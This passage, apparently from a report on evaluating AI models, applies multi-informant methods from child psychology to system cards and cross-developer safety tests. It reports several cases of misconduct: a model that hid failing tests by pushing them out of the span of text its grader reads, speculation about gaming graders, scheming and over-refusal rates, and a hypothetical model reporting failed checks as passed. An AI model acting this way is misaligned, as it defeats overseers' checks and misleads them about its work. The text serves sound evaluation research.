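In *Report Cards*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) ran a version of this test with AI in every role. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote descriptions of nine models, and Llama 3.1 405B matched pairs of these descriptions to new answers. Guessing would give an accuracy of .50. The table compares Llama's accuracy with that of a rule that assigned the better answers to the model with the better overall marks, and with Llama's accuracy when it was given a few of each model's earlier answers instead of a description.

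| Topic | Written description | Better-marks rule | Earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | .75 | .72 | .71 |
| School physics | .73 | .70 | .59 |
| School biology | .62 | .62 | .62 |
| Accepting changes that make it less helpful, harmless and honest | .74 | .56 | .90 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | .80 | .60 | .95 |

All the descriptions did better than chance, but on the school subjects they barely did better than the rule, so they added little to knowing which model was better. They added much more on the last two topics, which are closer to character. Earlier answers worked better still, partly because stock phrases made the models recognizable. When Yang and colleagues removed the style, the descriptions did better than the answers. A psychiatrist's portrait should have to outperform the same kinds of alternatives, as well as a plain list of trait scores.

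A portrait can also pass because one sentence is true, even if several others are false. *VibeCheck* (2024) addresses this by scoring each described difference separately, based on how consistently it distinguishes two models. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, tested many short descriptions of how a modified model differed from the original. An AI wrote each description from about 20 pairs of responses, and another AI used it to score new responses without being told which model had written them. A statistical correction kept the expected share of false discoveries to 5 percent.

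The best evidence that open-ended reading finds traits no rubric listed comes from researchers who edited ten facts in one model, including one about the capital of Albania. The model began to describe entertainers as political figures with links to Albania or the Soviet Union, but its answers to a standard set of yes-or-no personality questions barely changed. The method also rejected descriptions when there was little to find. For a model trained to forget Harry Potter, none of the 135 descriptions drawn from personality prompts passed.

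Pope and colleagues caution that even a description that passes may contain false clauses. This applies more strongly to clinical portraits, which explain behaviour as well as describe it. Readers might correctly match "a compulsive need to earn its worth" to a model that keeps asking whether its work is good enough. That would support the observation about asking, but not the explanation. An evaluator could give other readers a plain version that mentions only the asking. If they matched it to the model just as well, the clinical language would have added nothing that a reader could use.

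## What should be concluded when informants disagree?

Most of what psychologists know about conflicting informants comes from work with children. A teacher may report that a boy disrupts lessons, while his mother says he behaves well at home and the boy sees no problem. Clinicians seldom have a test that shows who is right, so they have had to work out what a disagreement can mean. People who assess AI models face the same difficulty when a model scores well for honesty in an audit but its users complain that it misleads them.

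In 1987, Thomas Achenbach, Stephanie McConaughy and Catherine Howell pooled 119 studies in which several informants had rated the same children's emotional and behavioural problems. They found these average correlations:

| Informants | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two of the same kind, such as both parents | .60 |
| Two of different kinds, such as a parent and a teacher | .28 |
| The child and someone else | .22 |

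In 2015, De Los Reyes and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 341 later studies. According to *Psychometric properties of the Brief Problem Monitor (BPM) in children*, the average correlation between informants was .28. It was slightly higher for visible problems such as aggression (.30) than for inner ones such as anxiety (.25). Agreement was still low after psychologists had spent more than 25 years with the chance to improve their questionnaires, so bad questionnaires are probably not the main cause of disagreement.

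Achenbach and his colleagues suggested that children behave differently in different places, and that each informant sees only some of those places. Two parents see a child in the same home, which would help explain the .60 correlation between their ratings. (They also talk to each other about the child, which would raise it without making either parent more accurate.) A low correlation between informants therefore doesn't show that either is a poor judge. As *Cross-Informant Agreement and Discrepancies in ADHD Assessment During Adolescence* points out, a teacher's ratings may match an outside standard acceptably while agreeing only modestly with a parent's.

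### Three readings and how to test them

De Los Reyes and three co-authors (2013) proposed the Operations Triad Model, which describes three possibilities. In *converging operations*, the informants' reports support the same conclusion. In *diverging operations*, the reports disagree because the target really behaves differently in the settings each informant sees. In *compensating operations*, they disagree because of a fault in the measurement, such as an unreliable scale or two questionnaires that ask about different things.

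Psychologists test for diverging operations by watching the child in both kinds of setting. In a 2009 study, De Los Reyes and colleagues observed preschool children with a parent and with an unfamiliar examiner. Children described as disruptive only by their parent tended to misbehave with the parent, while those described that way only by their teacher tended to misbehave with the examiner, a pattern that a measurement fault would not produce.

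With an AI model, an evaluator can also have each informant rate the sessions the other saw. Psychologists can't do this with a mother and a teacher, who each rate a child from their own memories. Suppose the office manager rates the bookkeeping model's candour 2, the outside reader of its logs rates it 4, and they then rate each other's sessions. If both give the manager's sessions a 2 and the outsider's sessions a 4, the model behaves differently in the two sets of sessions. If the manager gives everything a 2 and the outsider gives everything a 4, they have different standards, and a clearer rubric might help.

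Agreement among informants also needs testing. It is stronger evidence if they saw different sessions and if the model's response to planted errors matches their ratings.

### Seven informants on one model

Few records show as many informants on one model as Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026. The main ones were:

| Informant | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Automated audit | About 2,600 staged investigations | Much less misconduct than Opus 4.7, about as little as Mythos Preview |
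| Review of training | Several hundred thousand transcripts, which Opus 4.7 summarized | Speculation about how to satisfy a grader, against the intent of the task, in about 0.1% of episodes |
| Monitoring of internal use | Most of the company's own traffic | Rare attempts to get round restrictions |
| Pilot users, including staff | Their own work with early versions | Overconfidence, needless pauses, mild sycophancy |
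| AISI | Simulated safety research at an AI company | No spontaneous sabotage |
| Andon Labs | A simulated retail business | No clear cases of the misconduct seen in some earlier models |
| Claude Mythos Preview | A draft of the assessment and staff discussions about it | Broadly accurate and candid, with some gaps |

The last row is not a self-report, because Mythos Preview is a different model and was reviewing Anthropic's assessment, not its own conduct. (For Mythos Preview itself, Anthropic also had a psychiatrist's assessment.)

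The informants disagreed most clearly about overconfidence. Pilot users complained that Opus 4.8 was overconfident and argued too much about facts, but in Anthropic's targeted test, Opus 4.8 did more than ten times better than Opus 4.7. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the feedback doesn't fit its measurements, but sees no important contradiction.

The informants may disagree because they saw the model in different settings. Anthropic tests the model by asking for the exact command for a software tool it never saw in training, so the model should admit ignorance or check. A model could do that reliably and still argue stubbornly for a claim it has already made. The users' reports may also be wrong, because people are more likely to report an annoyance than its absence, and nobody counted how often the model annoyed them. Or there may be no conflict, since a model can be far less overconfident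 than its predecessor and still be too confident for its users.

Other results in the card favour the first explanation. On four tests of factual knowledge, Opus 4.8 had the lowest share of wrong answers among six Claude models, mainly because it declined to answer when unsure. So it doesn't seem overconfident about facts in general, and the complaints may be about how it behaves once an argument has started. Anthropic could check this by having people dispute true and false claims with both models, without knowing which model they are talking to, and counting how often each one defends a mistake.

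Most of the other informants couldn't have seen the speculation about graders, because it appeared in the model's reasoning during training, which users never read. Their silence is therefore weak evidence that the problem is harmless. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity suggested a higher rate, about 0.5 percent of sampled episodes, though that figure includes cases the company considers harmless. Anthropic concluded that the trend hadn't led to more unwanted behaviour. Mythos Preview's review objected that no evaluation specifically tests whether the model games its training, and Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements.

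### When two developers tested each other's models

In summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. An online summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, gives the main results.

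Both companies' results favoured o3 over Opus 4. Anthropic found o3 better aligned on most dimensions it measured. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest scheming rates in OpenAI's tests, and Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than off. Anthropic's finding deserves extra weight because a company has little reason to overrate a competitor's model.

OpenAI and Anthropic got different results for o4-mini. It held up well in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, which use tricks to get forbidden content out of a model. But Anthropic found it much more willing than Claude models or o3 to help simulated users with serious misuse, often with little persuasion. VentureBeat reported that both companies had found reasoning models, including o4-mini, resistant to jailbreaks, a summary that omits this difference. One plausible explanation is that o4-mini had learned to recognize tricks but was less wary of plain requests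 in long conversations with permissive instructions. Either company could test this by running the other's scenarios on the same model.

The two companies would also have ranked the models differently on excessive refusal. Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of OpenAI's factual questions, which did not allow looking anything up. In Anthropic's extreme scenarios, o3 had the highest rate of inappropriate refusals, about 4 percent, while Sonnet 4's rate was below 1 percent. Treating refusal as a single trait would hide that the Claude models were more cautious about stating facts, while o3 was more cautious about fulfilling requests.

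On one set of jailbreaks, Claude models scored slightly below OpenAI's reasoning models. OpenAI's staff read many of the failures and concluded that the automatic grader had caused most of the gap. In one example, a landlord asked how to hide his prejudice from prospective tenants. Sonnet 4 refused bluntly and passed, while Opus 4 advised him to use only lawful criteria that apply equally to everyone, and failed. If the staff had not read the responses, OpenAI might have reported this difference in style as a safety gap.

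### Five rules, one model, different verdicts

*Integrating multi-informant reports of youth mental health* notes that no consensus guidelines exist for combining informants' reports, so researchers choose among several rules. Suppose three informants rate the bookkeeping model's deceptiveness on a scale from 1 to 10, where 5 or more counts as deceptive. The developer's audit gives it 2, its users give it 3, and an outside evaluator gives it 8.

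| Rule | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (2 + 3 + 8) / 3 = 4.3 | Not deceptive |
| Any informant is enough | 8 is above 5 | Deceptive |
| All informants must agree | 2 and 3 are below 5 | Not deceptive |
| Weights for past accuracy of .2, .2 and .6 | .4 + .6 + 4.8 = 5.8 | Deceptive |
| Shared factor and informant factors | Shared score of 4, plus 4 points that only the evaluator sees | Not deceptive in general, but investigate |

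Averaging is common in research on children. *Associations between neighborhood built, social, or toxicant conditions and child externalizing behaviors* averages reports from up to four informants per child, on the grounds that each one adds valid information. Averaging cancels out independent errors, but it also blurs real differences between settings. The standard criteria for ADHD come closer to requiring agreement, since symptoms must be present in at least two settings. That makes sense for a disorder that should appear across settings, but an AI model may deceive only where the context suggests that no one will check, so requiring agreement could miss it.

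To weight informants by past accuracy, an evaluator needs cases where the truth is known. Anthropic's *AuditBench* supplies some with 56 language models in which researchers implanted hidden behaviours. An informant who finds those may still miss a fault that arose by accident. EigenBench's weights don't solve this problem because they come from the models' opinions of one another.

The last rule splits each rating into a part that all informants share and a part specific to each. To apply it to the table, suppose that over many models every informant's scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 2, and that any two informants correlate .50. The three scores are −1, 0 and +5 points from the average. The best estimate of the shared part is then their sum divided by 4, which is 1 point above average, or a score of 4. The evaluator's score is 4 points higher than that, nearly three times the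 standard deviation of the informant-specific part, so the gap needs explaining.

*Integrating Multiple Informants' Reports* tested a related method on reports of social anxiety in 127 adolescents. The method separates the common trait from the effects of each informant's setting and perspective. The resulting trait score predicted observed anxiety better than a single report or a simple average did. The method requires informants whose settings and perspectives differ. It also needs many targets, so estimates from only a couple of dozen AI models would be unreliable.

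None of these calculations accounts for whether the informants *could* have noticed deception. Suppose the evaluator read the tool logs and found that the model had reported failed checks as passed, while the users saw only its messages. Suppose 10 percent of such models are deceptive in this way. The evaluator catches 80 percent of them and wrongly accuses 5 percent of the non-deceptive models, so the evaluator's finding multiplies the odds of deception by 16. The audit catches 40 percent of deceptive models and the users catch 5 percent, and for simplicity neither raises false alarms. Neither reported deception in this case, which multiplies the odds by .60 for the audit and .95 for the users.

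If the informants' errors are independent, the odds that the model is deceptive rise from 1:9 to about 1:1, a probability of about 50 percent. If the users had been able to catch 80 percent of deceptive models, their low rating would have reduced that probability to about 18 percent. A low rating from users can therefore be strong evidence or almost none, depending on what they were able to observe.

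### Rare grave acts

In one session that Anthropic's monitoring picked up, an AI grader kept telling Opus 4.8 to continue because some tests were failing. Opus 4.8 opened the script behind these messages and learned that the grader read only the last 400 kilobytes of the record. It thought the grader was wrong to reject its work. It then made and carried out a plan to stop writing the word "failed" and to produce enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of the grader's view.

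This session would barely change an average over all the company's traffic. But a client who lets a model keep her accounts needs to know that it has hidden failures from a checker, even once. OpenAI faced a milder form of this problem when it ran each of its 13 scheming scenarios 100 times, because one extreme scenario can dominate the average. It therefore also counted the scenarios in which each model never schemed, or did so less than 5 or 50 percent of the time.

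Acting on any single alarm makes it less likely that rare acts are missed, but it also leads to more false accusations. Suppose 100 of 1,000 setups of a bookkeeping model are seriously deceptive, and three independent informants each catch half of the deceptive ones and wrongly accuse 5 percent of the others.

| Rule | Deceptive setups caught (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one informant | 88 | 128 |
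| At least two | 50 | 7 |
| All three | 12 or 13 | 0 |

Under the first rule, about 60 percent of alarms are false, and adding informants raises that share. With eight informants at the same error rate, the rule would wrongly flag a third of the honest setups. A developer who withdrew a model after every alarm would withdraw many without good reason, and staff who keep investigating false alarms start to ignore real ones.

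Any one informant's report should be enough to open an investigation, but not to decide it. An investigator reads the messages the informant cited and checks them against the tool log. If the act is real and serious, the investigator reports it as a specific act, along with the conditions under which it occurred. It need not raise the model's general score for deception, because one such session doesn't show that deception is common. This works best for acts that leave a trace. If an informant only has a feeling that a model is manipulative, an investigator can't settle the matter by checking the record, so it is worth waiting for a second informant's view.

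### How many independent informants are there?

The table for Opus 4.8 lists seven informants, but several of them rely on the same models. Opus 4.7 summarized the training transcripts and scored how well Opus 4.8 followed Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes the character the company wants. A version of Opus 4.7 without safety training was one of the audit's two investigators. The other was Mythos Preview, which later reviewed the whole assessment. All of these informants could miss a fault that Claude models tend to overlook.

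Anthropic tested whether its models favour Claude by telling them that either Claude or another company's model had written a transcript, then comparing the scores. Opus 4.8 showed no measurable bias, but Opus 4.7, which did much of the judging, scored transcripts attributed to Claude slightly higher, by up to 0.4 points on a ten-point scale. The same weaker model had written all the transcripts, so the test measured only favouritism towards a name. A judge without that bias could still share the target's idea of what counts as honest.

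Informants can also copy one another. Anthropic had to ask Mythos Preview not to read about earlier reviews, because otherwise it found its own review of the Opus 4.7 assessment and wrote a very similar one. The same problem arises when human staff discuss a model on Slack before reporting on it, or when two parents compare notes about their son.

Outside evaluators add more, though they often depend on the developer for evidence. AISI and Andon Labs chose their own tests, but AISI worked with an early version that Anthropic supplied. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was based on drafts and other material that Anthropic shared. A reviewer relying on such material can more easily spot a bad argument than notice that a transcript is missing. Meridian Labs and AISI also ran Petri on Opus 4.8 with judge models from three companies, which reduces reliance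 on Claude's judgment, although Opus 4.7 was still one of the judges and one of the two investigators.

The formula that Hossain and colleagues applied to AI judges gives a rough estimate of how much information is lost when informants' errors are correlated. Seven informants whose errors correlate at .50 provide as much information as 1.75 independent ones. Nobody has measured the actual correlation for a system card. An evaluator with money for one more informant should probably look for someone with a different employer and access to different sessions, rather than add another model to the audit.

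Even independent informants can all miss a behavior if none of them observes the situations in which it occurs. The reports on Opus 4.8 largely agreed that it had become less reckless, but none of them covered the kind of security exercise in which it later took severely harmful actions.
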